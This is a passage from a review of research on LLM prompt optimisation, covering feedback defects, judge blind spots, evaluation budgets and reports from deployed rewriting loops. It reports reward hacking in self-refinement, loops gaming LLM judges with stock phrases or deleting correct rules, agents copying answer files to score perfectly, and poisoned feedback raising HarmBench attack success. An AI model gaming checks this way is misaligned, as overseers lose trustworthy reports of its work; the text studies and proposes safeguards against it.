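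Darshan and Divekar attribute part of this failure to dilution. When one call has to turn critiques of four criteria into three paragraphs of suggestions, it tends to produce general advice about good writing. Specificity fell from 9.0 to 3.7 when they combined the criteria at this stage. The optimizer model followed the suggestions closely in every arrangement, with average ratings of 7.8 to 8.8 out of 10, so ignored suggestions don't explain the failure.

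Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave both sets of ratings. The design of the specificity scale is partly responsible for the result. The rater had to judge how well the suggestions focused on one named criterion, and to give the lowest score to text that mostly addressed other criteria. Joint feedback would therefore lose points even if it gave excellent, concrete advice on all four criteria. Low specificity also predicted the gains poorly: with DeepSeek v4, specificity again fell by about half, yet SCC improved as much as SSC.

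Dilution also can't explain why SSS failed with Qwen3, since its feedback was highly specific. Darshan and Divekar took the best instruction for each criterion from the separate runs and put all four in one prompt. The average correlation fell from 0.305 to 0.220, below the starting prompt's 0.284. They chose the instructions using the test data, which should have favoured the combination. Five other ways of choosing and combining instructions also scored below the starting prompt.

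They suspect that long instructions drew attention away from short ones. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction was still about four. They did not test this by making the lengths equal. Whatever the cause, a developer who improves the parts of a prompt separately still has to test them together.

The problem is less severe with stronger models. With DeepSeek v4 in every role, all the arrangements improved. Darshan and Divekar stress that the separate prompts gained most, but they also started lowest, rising from 0.287 to 0.403. The four arrangements with a single prompt finished between 0.409 and 0.429. For someone who only needs the best judge, the single prompt was at least as good and took one call instead of four.

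### A defect in the starting prompt

Textual feedback can make sense for each failed example and still miss the reason they all failed. In the ACL workshop paper *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) report such a case in the official GEPA starting prompt for GSM8K. The prompt asks for a JSON object with the final answer first and the step-by-step solution second, so the model has to give an answer before it has done any working. In one example, the model gave 8 as the number of apples in two bags of three, then wrote "2 x 3 = 8" as its solution.

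They tested this prompt, a version with the two fields swapped, and a one-line prompt that asked only for an answer in JSON. They used Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode switched off, as the task model and Qwen3-8B as the optimizer model. They propose VISTA as a repair. The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test questions.

| Starting prompt | Before optimisation | After GEPA | After VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
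| Answer before solution | 23.81% | 13.50% | 87.57% |
| Solution before answer | 85.59% | 86.53% | 87.34% |
| One line, answer only | 20.67% | 21.68% | 85.67% |

Swapping the two fields by hand raised the score by almost 62 points, and further optimisation added at most two. GEPA never made the swap. The failed outputs contained bad arithmetic, so the optimiser model wrote instructions for better arithmetic. One rewritten prompt gained a page of guidelines on round trips, discounts and tips, and a reminder that 250 + 375 + 320 makes 945, "not 940". These additions could not help much, because the prompted model wrote its answer before it began to calculate.

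Liu and colleagues sorted GEPA's diagnoses into categories and found none that mentioned the order of the fields, with either Qwen3-8B or GPT-4o mini as the optimizer model. They conclude that the models tend not to consider this kind of cause. The starting prompt may also have discouraged the change, since it includes a warning that any deviation from the format will result in an error. But GEPA did no better with the one-line prompt, which has no such warning.

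The evidence that GEPA failed to find the defect is stronger than the evidence that accuracy fell. All the experiments used one random seed, and GEPA finished at 23.43 per cent with GPT-4o mini as the optimizer model, almost where it began. The published record of a GEPA search from the defective prompt shows accuracy rising from 26 to 38 per cent on the 50 validation questions. A developer who looked only at validation accuracy would have thought the loop was working. The gap between 38 per cent on validation and 13.50 per cent on the test is too large to be luck alone, and the paper does not explain it.

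VISTA separates diagnosis from rewriting. One model call reads the failures and proposes three possible causes, usually from a list of common faults in prompts. Another call writes a new prompt for each cause. The program then tests all three prompts on eight examples and keeps the best if it improves on the current prompt. Occasionally, the program starts again from a blank prompt so that no assumptions carry over from the original.

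Most of VISTA's improvement came from the list, without which it reached only 22.97 per cent. People wrote the list, and its first entry describes the defect in the starting prompt, an output format that requires the final answer before the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that a checklist helps a loop find a fault that is on it, but gives little reason to expect VISTA to find a structural fault that nobody has listed.

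GEPA can sometimes recover from a bad starting prompt. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately started from weak prompts on seven tasks. One told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets, and another to refuse to answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both task model and optimizer model, GEPA raised average accuracy from 31.1 to 70.9 per cent, while MIPROv2 reached only 44.0. On GSM8K, GEPA raised accuracy from 32.6 to 96.8 per cent. Written feedback evidently helps an optimization loop escape some bad instructions that a search guided by scores alone can't.

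ESPO, the method Liu, Tang and colleagues propose, shows the optimizer model all the training errors at once and has it group them into three to seven patterns before it rewrites the prompt. This should make a fault that affects every answer easier to notice than in GEPA's small batches. The most striking result seems to support this. With Qwen3 32B on GSM8K, GEPA reached 35.4 per cent and ESPO 91.4 per cent, a gap the researchers attribute to a mismatch in output format that ESPO's diagnosis identified.

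That comparison may be unfair to GEPA. Its GSM8K prompt is exactly 660 characters long for Qwen3 32B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models, and its prompt lengths for three other tasks also match across these four models. According to the paper, every method ran from scratch for each model, but the matching lengths suggest that GEPA's prompts for Sonnet were reused. With Claude Haiku 4.5, where the lengths differ, GEPA recovered from 17.0 to 90.0 per cent.

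### A grader with the writer's blind spots

An LLM judge is often the same model that wrote the work it grades. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied this setup with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 23 college application essays. The model graded each essay from 1 to 10 under a written rubric and suggested changes. The same model then revised the essay under a different system prompt. After five rounds, three people graded each version under the same rubric, and none of them saw more than one version from the same series of revisions.

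GPT-3.5's grades rose far above the human ones and stayed high even when the human grades fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both kept rising. With GPT-4, the model's grades were also inflated, but less so, and the human grades improved towards the end.

A separate copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, gave grades close to the human ones, so the model could grade reasonably well when it had not taken part in the revisions. The inflation also depended on how many earlier rounds the writer and the grader saw. The grades diverged from the human ones when both saw the same number, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the numbers differed. With so few essays, the experiment could have missed a smaller gap.

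Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because one model plays both. But the separate copy was the same model too, so sharing the conversation seems to have mattered more than sharing the model. In a rewriting loop, it may therefore help to show the judge each output without the history of criticism and revision.

In another 2024 study, Pan, He and colleagues (a different group whose first author is also named Pan) had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement. They report that the tweets also became more toxic, according to simulated human readers. Toxicity, like the shop's rule about addresses, was left out of the score, whereas the essay grader misjudged the quality it was supposed to measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) links both studies to the deployed system whose prompt took on the judge's preferred vocabulary.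 Both experiments revised texts rather than prompts, and they used models that are now old.

More recent work has looked at why models miss faults in their own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected errors in their own output with how often they corrected the same kinds of error when these came from outside. Its measure of this blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. The models could recognise many of these errors but rarely started to correct themselves.

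*RefineBench* (2025) found that models also struggle to work out what needs fixing. When Llama 3.1 70B revised its own answers without help, the share that met every requirement went from 4.7 to 4.6 per cent by the fifth attempt. With guidance on what to fix, the share reached 69.7 per cent. Giving the model the full list of requirements, without saying which ones it had missed, raised the final result by 43.6 points. If a loop's feedback comes from a model, a written list of requirements may therefore help more than another round of open-ended criticism.

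Outside feedback helps a revision loop only if the loop keeps the resulting improvements. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model insert errors into answers to 500 hard questions. The errors were of four kinds, including reversing cause and effect and removing a crucial detail. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B then revised each answer, once with simulated user feedback about the error and once without. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent for Gemini and from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent for Qwen.

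A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with feedback. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6 per cent of these cases and chose the uncorrected answer or called a tie in the rest. For Qwen3-8B's revisions, it preferred the corrected answer in 80.9 per cent of such cases. A validation gate that relied on this judge would often reject changes that the model could not have made without feedback.

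Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested for shared blind spots more directly by having Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had fixed the error. Gemini chose the corrected revision 87.7 per cent of the time for errors it had been able to fix without help, and 72.2 per cent of the time for errors where it had needed feedback.

This could mean that some errors are hard for any model to see. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the same difficulty about claims that judges favour their own work. It proposes comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks an equally wrong answer from a similar model. Only the difference is evidence of favouritism, and the rest is poor judging on hard questions. The experiment with Gemini did not include this comparison. For a developer, the effect on the loop is much the same either way,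 because the judge is least reliable on the problems the writer most needs help with.

The results from real conversations look worse. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 34 per cent of cases for Gemini and 54 per cent for Qwen. But a model also decided which answers counted as corrected, and its decisions for these conversations agreed poorly with a human check. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for these conversations and 0.81 for the inserted errors.

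A better judge may not help if it can't see the result that matters. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which an agent revised a piece of work over many cycles, while simulated users it could not access determined how well each version did. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56 per cent of them brought no improvement or made things worse. When the loop accepted changes based on the agent's claims, it lost 19 per cent of the best result it had reached.

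Park and Choi then added a strong judge that read the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. The judge rejected 38 per cent of the real improvements, and 44 per cent of the changes it accepted made the real result worse. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it met the goal, the same judge accepted no false improvements. Similarly, a judge can check the shop's replies against the policy text, but it can't tell from the replies alone whether customers find them clear.

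A gain can be real even when the same model guides the optimisation loop and grades its result. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 as the judge during optimisation, then had judges from other model families re-score the outputs of ten of its prompts and ten prompts from a rival method. Its prompts still scored higher under every judge. These judges compared each output with a reference answer, which leaves less room for preferences the models share to affect the scores, so the test provides little evidence about open-ended grading.

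The choice of judge can shape the prompt. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts optimised for a lenient judge transferred better to a strict judge than prompts optimised for a strict judge did to a lenient one. Some scored higher with the strict judge than prompts optimised for it. The paper therefore recommends optimising with lenient judges. However, it selected prompts by single estimates of their scores, without measuring the uncertainty, and its advice needs testing on more pairs of judges.

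### False scores

An optimizer model normally has no way to check the scores it receives. If someone makes harmful outputs look successful, the model may treat whatever produced them as good practice and write it into the prompt. Accidental errors, such as a corrupted label in a production system, can also mislead the model.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, used HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, to study deliberate manipulation of prompt optimisation. Manipulated feedback raised the attack success rate of the optimised systems by up to 48 percentage points. Manipulating only the queries used in optimisation did much less damage. One simple form of false feedback, which required no access to the scoring model, raised the success rate by 23 points. A lightweight defence reduced that increase to 7 points without making the system less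 useful.

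## Studies of many optimisation runs: when rewriting helps

Faulty feedback explains some failures, but developers also need to know how often rewriting works when nothing is obviously wrong. They can't learn this from a single run, because two runs with the same model, task and method can end with different prompts. Pooling dozens or hundreds of runs shows how often the final prompt beats the starting one and whether success depends more on the optimiser, the task or the model.

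Pooled runs are less useful for showing why a rewrite helps or hurts. Suppose 100 shops optimise their returns prompts, and the prompts that gain long lists of exceptions tend to lose accuracy. The lists may cause the loss, or the optimiser model may write long lists mainly for shops whose customers send confusing messages. Researchers can compare optimisers fairly by running each one on every task, but they don't choose the edits, so a link between an edit and a gain is only an association.

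### How often a run beats its starting prompt

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers, including APE and OPRO, three times on each of four tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model, 49 per cent of the 72 runs ended with a prompt that scored below the unoptimised one. In another 72 runs with Amazon's Nova Lite, the average over three runs fell below the unoptimised score in 14 of the 24 combinations of optimiser and task, tied with it in three and beat it in seven.

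About half the runs with Haiku failed, which is what chance would produce if rewriting did nothing, but the results differed by task. On a task built from HelpSteer2, a dataset for training models that score responses, all six optimisers improved on the starting prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 runs on that task succeeded, about 35 of the other 54 (65 per cent) must have failed, which would mean that rewriting usually lowered the score on the other three tasks.

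Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps only when a task rewards a form of output that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. They offer a ten-minute test for whether a task is like this, to run before paying for an optimiser. The idea is plausible, but it rests largely on one successful task, and the success depended on the model. With Nova Lite, five of the six optimisers lowered the average score on HelpSteer2. The training sets had only 20 questions, so selection noise probably caused some of the failures.

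The same paper tests whether the prompts in a two-agent system need to be optimised jointly. The researchers combined ten prompts for one agent with ten for the other, then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the first agent's prompt, the second agent's prompt, and the interaction between them. An interaction means that some pairs of prompts do better or worse than their separate effects predict.

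The interaction can look large simply because there are so many pairs of prompts. In one example, it accounts for 2 per cent of the variance and the first agent's prompt for 0.6 per cent. But the interaction has 81 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, and the prompt has 9, so the interaction contributes about 0.025 per cent per degree of freedom and the prompt 0.067. The F statistic divides this per-degree figure by the corresponding figure for random noise, so it is about 1 when there is no effect. Zhang and colleagues found F below 1 for every interaction they tested, which suggests that developers of these systems could optimise each prompt separately.

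Other systems may behave differently. In *MAS-PromptBench*, a benchmark for multi-agent systems, GEPA improved a single agent on all five tasks. With several agents, its effects ranged from large gains to severe drops, depending on the task and how the agents were connected. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their analysis at about $80, so a developer can check for interactions before choosing a method.

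### Which edits go with gains

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen compared each prompt in a run with the one that replaced it, because results for whole runs can't show which edits mattered. They collected about 20,000 pairs from 11 datasets and five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The main analysis uses only the 2,095 pairs produced by the MIPROv2 optimiser in DSPy, a software library. The other 17,708 pairs, from TextGrad and GEPA, serve as a rougher check on the direction of the results.

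GPT-4o rated every prompt from 1 to 10 on features such as clarity, irrelevant material, and instructions to monitor one's own reasoning. For each feature, Gong and Wen compared the change in accuracy after rewrites that raised the feature's rating with the change after rewrites that didn't.

A plain comparison would be misleading, because optimisers edit long or struggling prompts differently from short or successful ones. Gong and Wen adjust for this by weighting. They first estimate e(X), the probability that a rewrite increases the feature, given facts about the earlier prompt (X) such as its length, its room for improvement, the dataset and the step in the run. With P as the overall share of rewrites that increase the feature, the weights are:

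w = P / e(X) for rewrites that increase the feature

w = (1 − P) / (1 − e(X)) for the others

Suppose there are 100 long prompts and 100 short ones, and rewrites add self-monitoring advice to 80 of the long ones and 20 of the short ones. P is 0.5 because 100 of the 200 rewrites add the advice. Each of the 80 long prompts therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each of the 20 short ones gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. After weighting, the 80 and the 20 each count as 50 prompts, so length no longer distorts the comparison.

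This works only for differences the researchers measured. Gong and Wen acknowledge that an optimiser may add an instruction because earlier prompts kept failing, and that most rewrites change several features at once.

They ran 60 tests, one for each feature in each of five groups of tasks. Eleven were significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold, where about three would be expected by chance alone. Two, both in sequential reasoning, remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. In that group, the change in accuracy was 6.0 points worse for rewrites that added irrelevant material than for other rewrites, and 6.2 points better for those that added self-monitoring instructions.

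The label "sequential reasoning" is broader than the evidence, because both results come from a single dataset of puzzles about the last letters of words. The finding on self-monitoring is better supported. A simple count of reasoning words gave a similar result on the same puzzles, and so did the pairs from TextGrad and GEPA. The finding on irrelevant material is harder to interpret. Gong and Wen use word count as a check on it, but on these puzzles rewrites that added words were associated with gains. The added words may have been mostly relevant, or GPT-4o's ratings may be unreliable.

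In a separate set of 15 tests on inserted phrases, two associations remained significant after correction. Phrases such as "make sure to" were associated with lower arithmetic scores, but this result came mostly from one small sample. Requests to be brief or simple were associated with a loss of 8.3 points on logic tasks, and the loss appeared in both logic datasets.

The remaining patterns are exploratory. For example, most features that make a prompt more complex had negative estimates in mathematics, but these were not statistically significant after correction. The models already solved 97 per cent of the mathematics problems on average, so a rewrite could lower the score much more than raise it. Gong and Wen argue that this ceiling effect explains little, because room for improvement and gain were almost uncorrelated across all the pairs (0.047), but the effect could still be strong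 in mathematics itself. Their predictions of success on task types left out of the analysis were worse than chance. The results are therefore more useful for suggesting experiments than for choosing edits.

### Why the same optimiser helps one model and not another

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested eight task models with six optimisers, for about $800 in total. Every run started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the new prompts for the optimisers that needed a model to write them. The researchers used 559 puzzles for optimisation and 559 for the final test, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move.

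The six optimisers are GEPA, MIPROv2, COPRO, BFS, BRS and SIMBA. COPRO rewrites instructions using only scores. BFS and BRS leave the instruction unchanged and add worked examples that the model got right. SIMBA can add examples or rules drawn from comparing good and bad attempts. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Worst optimiser | Significant gain |
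|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 (SIMBA) | 4.95 (BRS, MIPROv2) | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 (GEPA) | 7.69 (COPRO) | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 (GEPA) | 8.23 (MIPROv2) | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 (GEPA) | 10.61 (MIPROv2) | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 (GEPA) | 14.49 (MIPROv2) | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 (SIMBA) | 27.01 (GEPA) | Yes |
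| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 31.72 (prompt unchanged) | 23.20 (BFS) | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | 32.74 (SIMBA) | 28.92 (BFS) | No |

Lesort and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. But 14 combinations of model and optimiser showed a significant gain, and chance alone would produce only about two, so most of the gains are probably real.

Prompts from BFS and MIPROv2 scored below the starting prompt more often than not. GEPA improved the average for six of the eight models, but it was the least useful optimiser for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model with the most to gain. All four optimisers that significantly helped Flash Lite can add worked examples, and the SIMBA prompts that produced the largest gain consisted mostly of examples. In 21 of the 141 runs, the optimiser found nothing better and returned the original prompt.

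A low starting score did not predict a large gain. GPT-4o Mini failed on 94 per cent of the puzzles and hardly improved, presumably because no instruction could enable it to find the right moves. This supports the coin-flip study's narrower idea of headroom as the gap between what a model does by default and what it can do.

Prompts did not transfer reliably between models either. Lesort and colleagues tried prompts optimised for one model on the others and found 31 gains, 16 losses and two ties. The prompt for Jev, a model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, improved all seven other models. The best prompt for Flash Lite made five of the seven worse.

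The benchmark also tests whether higher puzzle scores carry over to playing chess. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play up to ten moves against a chess engine from standard openings, and measured how much worse each move was than the engine's choice. The prompts optimised on puzzles did not significantly improve the average move, and Flash Lite attempted an illegal move 10 times in 267, compared with 5 in 278 before optimisation. Even on the puzzles, gains could hide losses, as with the churn in the hearsay experiment. Qwen's overall score rose while its score on one band of moderately hard puzzles fell.

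### Evaluation budgets

An optimiser needs enough calls to the task model to distinguish good prompts from ones that scored well by chance. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six optimisers, including their own, BudgetAPO, on seven benchmarks with five open models, capping each run at 250 calls. Every run started from "You are a helpful assistant", which doesn't describe the task. The table covers 105 runs per optimiser. The starting prompt scored 59.0 on average.

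| Optimiser | Average score | Runs that returned a new prompt | Share of new prompts more than 1 point worse than the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetAPO | 63.5 | 91 | 13% |
| OPRO | 61.5 | 80 | 15% |
| aPSF | 61.2 | 105 | 30% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.0 | 105 | 27% |
| GEPA | 59.9 | 15 | 7% |
| GrIPS | 59.8 | 88 | 22% |

These failure rates are well below the coin-flip study's 49 per cent, partly because the measure ignores losses of up to one point. The empty starting prompt probably also lowers them, since almost any description of the task improves on it.

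GEPA returned the starting prompt in 86 per cent of its runs, mainly because on most tasks it first tests that prompt on 300 validation examples, which takes more calls than the cap allows. With GPT-OSS-20B, its average stayed at about 60 up to 300 calls and rose to 64.3 at 350. It needed 500 calls to match BudgetAPO's result with 100. Giving GEPA a smaller validation set could presumably avoid some of this waste.

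BudgetAPO first runs the starting prompt on 16 examples to estimate σ, the standard deviation of the score on a single example. It then chooses the number of examples s that should bring the standard error of an average down to τ = 0.10:

s = (σ / τ)²

The number of examples, s, must be between 10 and 30. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, σ is about 0.48, so s is 23. Each extra example reduces the number of rewrites the program can test. BudgetAPO tests two candidates per round, so 250 calls allow 11 rounds with 10 examples but only 4 with 25. Every candidate in a run is tested on the same examples.

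Liu and colleagues report that choosing s this way, instead of always using 20, improved results by 1.8 points on average with Gemma-4-31B. Most of the gain came from HotpotQA, where results improved by 8.2 points. But BudgetAPO used the minimum of 10 examples in all three HotpotQA runs, so the benefit there probably came from extra rounds rather than more precise scores. On SuperGPQA, where the scores were noisier, a fixed 20 did slightly better.

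A larger budget eventually stops helping. BudgetAPO's score peaked at 150 calls with GPT-OSS-20B and was flat from 250 to 1,000 calls with Gemma-4-31B. In Chen's audit of sampling and selecting prompts without feedback, sampling more prompts even lowered test accuracy on one mathematics benchmark.

The evidence on larger budgets for GEPA is mixed. In *FLARE*, Sundararaman, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared light and heavy budgets on labelling the emotions in short texts, with validation sets of 10 to 1,000 examples. They describe the gains from the heavy budget as sporadic, but it did better in 12 of 16 comparisons and averaged about 2 points higher across all 16. Scores varied so much between runs that a developer who ran GEPA once might not notice the difference.

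### The starting point and the evidence shown to the optimizer model

Sundararaman and colleagues designed FLARE to give the optimizer model far more evidence than GEPA does. At every step, the optimizer sees all the training examples and the result on every validation example. With GPT-5.1, FLARE raised the emotion-labelling score from 37.5 to 52.7 using 100 validation examples, while GEPA's best result was 43.6. With 1,000 examples, FLARE reached only 50.2. FLARE also beat GEPA on all nine other combinations of task and model, sometimes by a small margin. In its best configuration, FLARE used about 2.3 times as many calls as GEPA's heavy budget.

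Some of FLARE's gain came from learning the habits of the people who labelled the data. At one step, the optimizer model identified that they had labelled exaggerated praise, such as calling somebody a "legendary icon", as neutral, and it added a rule to match. That rule is right for an author who wants to reproduce those labels, but it is drift if the author wants to know whether a text expresses admiration.

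Showing the optimiser model more examples per update doesn't always improve test accuracy. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) optimised a prompt and the code that extracts the answer on eight hard reasoning tasks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared one, three and five examples per update. One example gave the best test accuracy on three tasks, three examples on another three, and five on two. Each setting had only three runs, so some of these differences are probably noise. With more examples per update, early progress was often faster but then levelled off.

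The length of each record matters in a similar way. For programs that play Atari games, Nie and colleagues compared feedback after every action with feedback on a longer stretch of play. Each kind of feedback worked better in four of the eight games.

They also varied what the optimiser started from. In two data-science competitions, it improved either one large function or several small ones. The best run came from the small functions in one competition and from the large function in the other. Where the small functions won, their best run beat 86.6 per cent of the public entries, against 72.7 per cent for the large one. But the two designs had almost identical average accuracies (79.65 and 79.69 per cent), so the difference may only reflect one lucky run.

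A final experiment varied all three choices together for the program that runs a coding agent. Test scores across 18 combinations ranged from 33 to 80 per cent, and Nie and colleagues conclude that the process is highly sensitive to such choices. But each score comes from only 15 test tasks. If all 18 programs were equally good and each faced its own random tasks, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, compared with the actual figure of 11. Because the programs shared the same tasks, chance should have produced a standard deviation somewhat below 13, so the choices may still matter, but the experiment is too small to show which ones do.

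### Conditions associated with success

The table lists the evidence for five conditions. A developer can check the first two with little effort by reading some failed outputs and trying a few hand-written changes before starting a long run.

| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Evidence against, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Room to improve | All six optimisers raised the average score from a starting prompt with no task instructions (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-4o Mini failed on 94% of chess puzzles and hardly gained (Lesort and colleagues) |
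| An output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default | All six optimisers gained on HelpSteer2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | Only one task showed this, and five of six optimisers lost on it with Nova Lite |
| Good scoring | Testing every candidate on the same examples added 1.4 points on average (Liu and colleagues) | None of these studies compared an accurate scorer with a poor one |
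| A strong task model | GPT-5.1 gained 15 points on emotion labels (Sundararaman and colleagues) | The two strongest of the eight chess models showed no significant gain |
| A sufficient budget | GEPA usually returned the starting prompt with 250 calls and improved with more (Liu and colleagues) | BudgetAPO stopped improving after 150 to 250 calls |

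## Reports from deployed systems

Most experiments on prompt rewriting use tasks that researchers chose and answers they had reason to trust. Companies also run rewriting loops for months on work that customers depend on, where faults can come from parts nobody thought to test, such as the code that parses a model's replies. Reports from these systems can describe failures that a planned experiment would miss. They are weaker evidence about causes, because their writers usually built the system and had no comparable one without the suspected fault. They also cover only the faults somebody noticed, and outsiders can rarely check the reports.

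### Rewriting loops in contract and code review

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026) covers several months of such loops. Its author, Wahi, also wrote the formal account of over-optimisation. The loops used ten suites (sets of test cases), nine from reviewing contracts and compliance documents and one from rating code quality. Some loops rewrote the prompt of an agent that does this work. Another rewrote the prompt of an LLM judge to bring its code ratings closer to those of expert engineers.

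The code judge gives ratings from 1 to 5 for qualities such as readability. Its proxy score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between its ratings and the experts', so lower is better. In an early prototype, this score rewarded the loop for destroying the judge's prompt:

1. The optimizer model replaced the whole scoring rubric with a short placeholder.
2. Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose that contained none of the expected rating fields.
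3. The program couldn't find any ratings, but instead of reporting an error it recorded a 3 for every quality.
4. The mean error improved from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the broken prompt as the best candidate.

A person found the fault during an audit. The error fell because the original judge was too generous. Suppose experts rate four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 1.25 on average, while rating everything 3 would be off by only 0.5. In the real data, too, the original judge was slightly worse than a program that always answers 3. A developer who had calculated that baseline would have known the judge was poor before trying to improve it.

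The opposite mistake also occurred. One rewrite had the agent return a list of findings instead of a single JSON object. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the list, so a sound rewrite could get a score of zero.

In the compliance suites, an LLM judge compares the agent's reason for each finding with a human reviewer's reason. The judge gave too much weight to certain stock terms. The optimizer model then changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. Wahi reports that the agent's precision at finding defects did not improve, but gives no figures.

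The size of that rise is uncertain. Each compliance suite has at most 19 cases, and no suite that small can produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases. The starting rate may also be an underestimate, since the judge failed at least one correct explanation for lacking the standard phrase.

A wrong label did more damage, because it led a loop to delete correct rules. A program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses required in its jurisdiction, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The loop then treated the correct answer as an error and removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt,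 which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job. Unlike the random wrong answers that Melcer and colleagues tested, the tax label contradicted one specific rule, so the optimizer model could satisfy the label by deleting that rule.

Some agents cheated even without a rewrite. In early runs they could open files, and they copied the expected answers from earlier test results left in their workspace. On a suite of 47 contract cases they scored 100 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent after Wahi removed the files and tools. The same thing happened on five other suites, where scores without the files and tools ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 per cent. The cheating was exposed by a badly written test case that required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reviewer would do that, so the agents could only have got a perfect score by using the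 answer file.

### Attempts to improve the judge

Wahi tuned the code judge's prompt on 15 directories of code until the judge gave the exact reference rating for 80 per cent of them. With the same prompt, the judge matched only 51.9 per cent of the full suite of 54 directories. The 54 appear to include the 15. If so, the judge matched 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning and 16 of the other 39 (41 per cent), a larger drop on new cases than the published figures suggest.

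Part of the drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers rated the 15 directories, while a model tuned to imitate the engineers rated the other 39. The model's ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Wahi admits that this puts a model in the position the paper warns against, but says the alternative was no benchmark.

Six rounds of changes to the judge's prompt produced one improvement. Stricter definitions, limits on the rating for known defects and instructions to check the reasoning all left exact agreement between 42.6 and 46.3 per cent. In the last round, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged and only moved the written reasons ahead of the rating, and agreement rose to 51.9 per cent. A similar swap fixed the GSM8K prompt that put the answer before the solution. Wahi's evidence is much weaker, since exact matches rose only from 25 in the first round to 28 in the last,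 with one run each, though the mean error also fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Wahi's main proposal is to treat the judge's verdict as advice and give the final decision to mechanical checks. The work is split so that no component can both propose a change and apply it:

1. A critic model reads the failed training cases and explains what went wrong, but may not suggest wording.
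2. The optimizer model, which has no tools, drafts a small edit.
3. Mechanical checks reject an edit that adds more than one example, normally also one that changes more than two instructions, and any that tells the agent to open files or run commands. They also reject an edit that changes the required output format.
4. An LLM auditor reads the edit and judges matters such as whether it will work on new cases.
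5. A coordinating agent applies the edit if it has passed both reviews, reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

Let S be the current prompt, p the edit and S ⊕ p the edited prompt. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes the mechanical checks, T(p) is 1 if the auditor approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The loop applies and keeps an edit only if:

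M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

The auditor therefore can't reinstate an edit that the mechanical checks reject. The second condition works like a validation gate but uses the training cases.

In suites of at least 20 cases, the loop also sets some aside at the start and never shows them to the critic, the optimizer model or the auditor. The loop uses only the overall pass rate on these cases, to check for overfitting. The suites also contain deliberately impossible cases, modelled on the accidental one that exposed the cheating, and a perfect score triggers an investigation.

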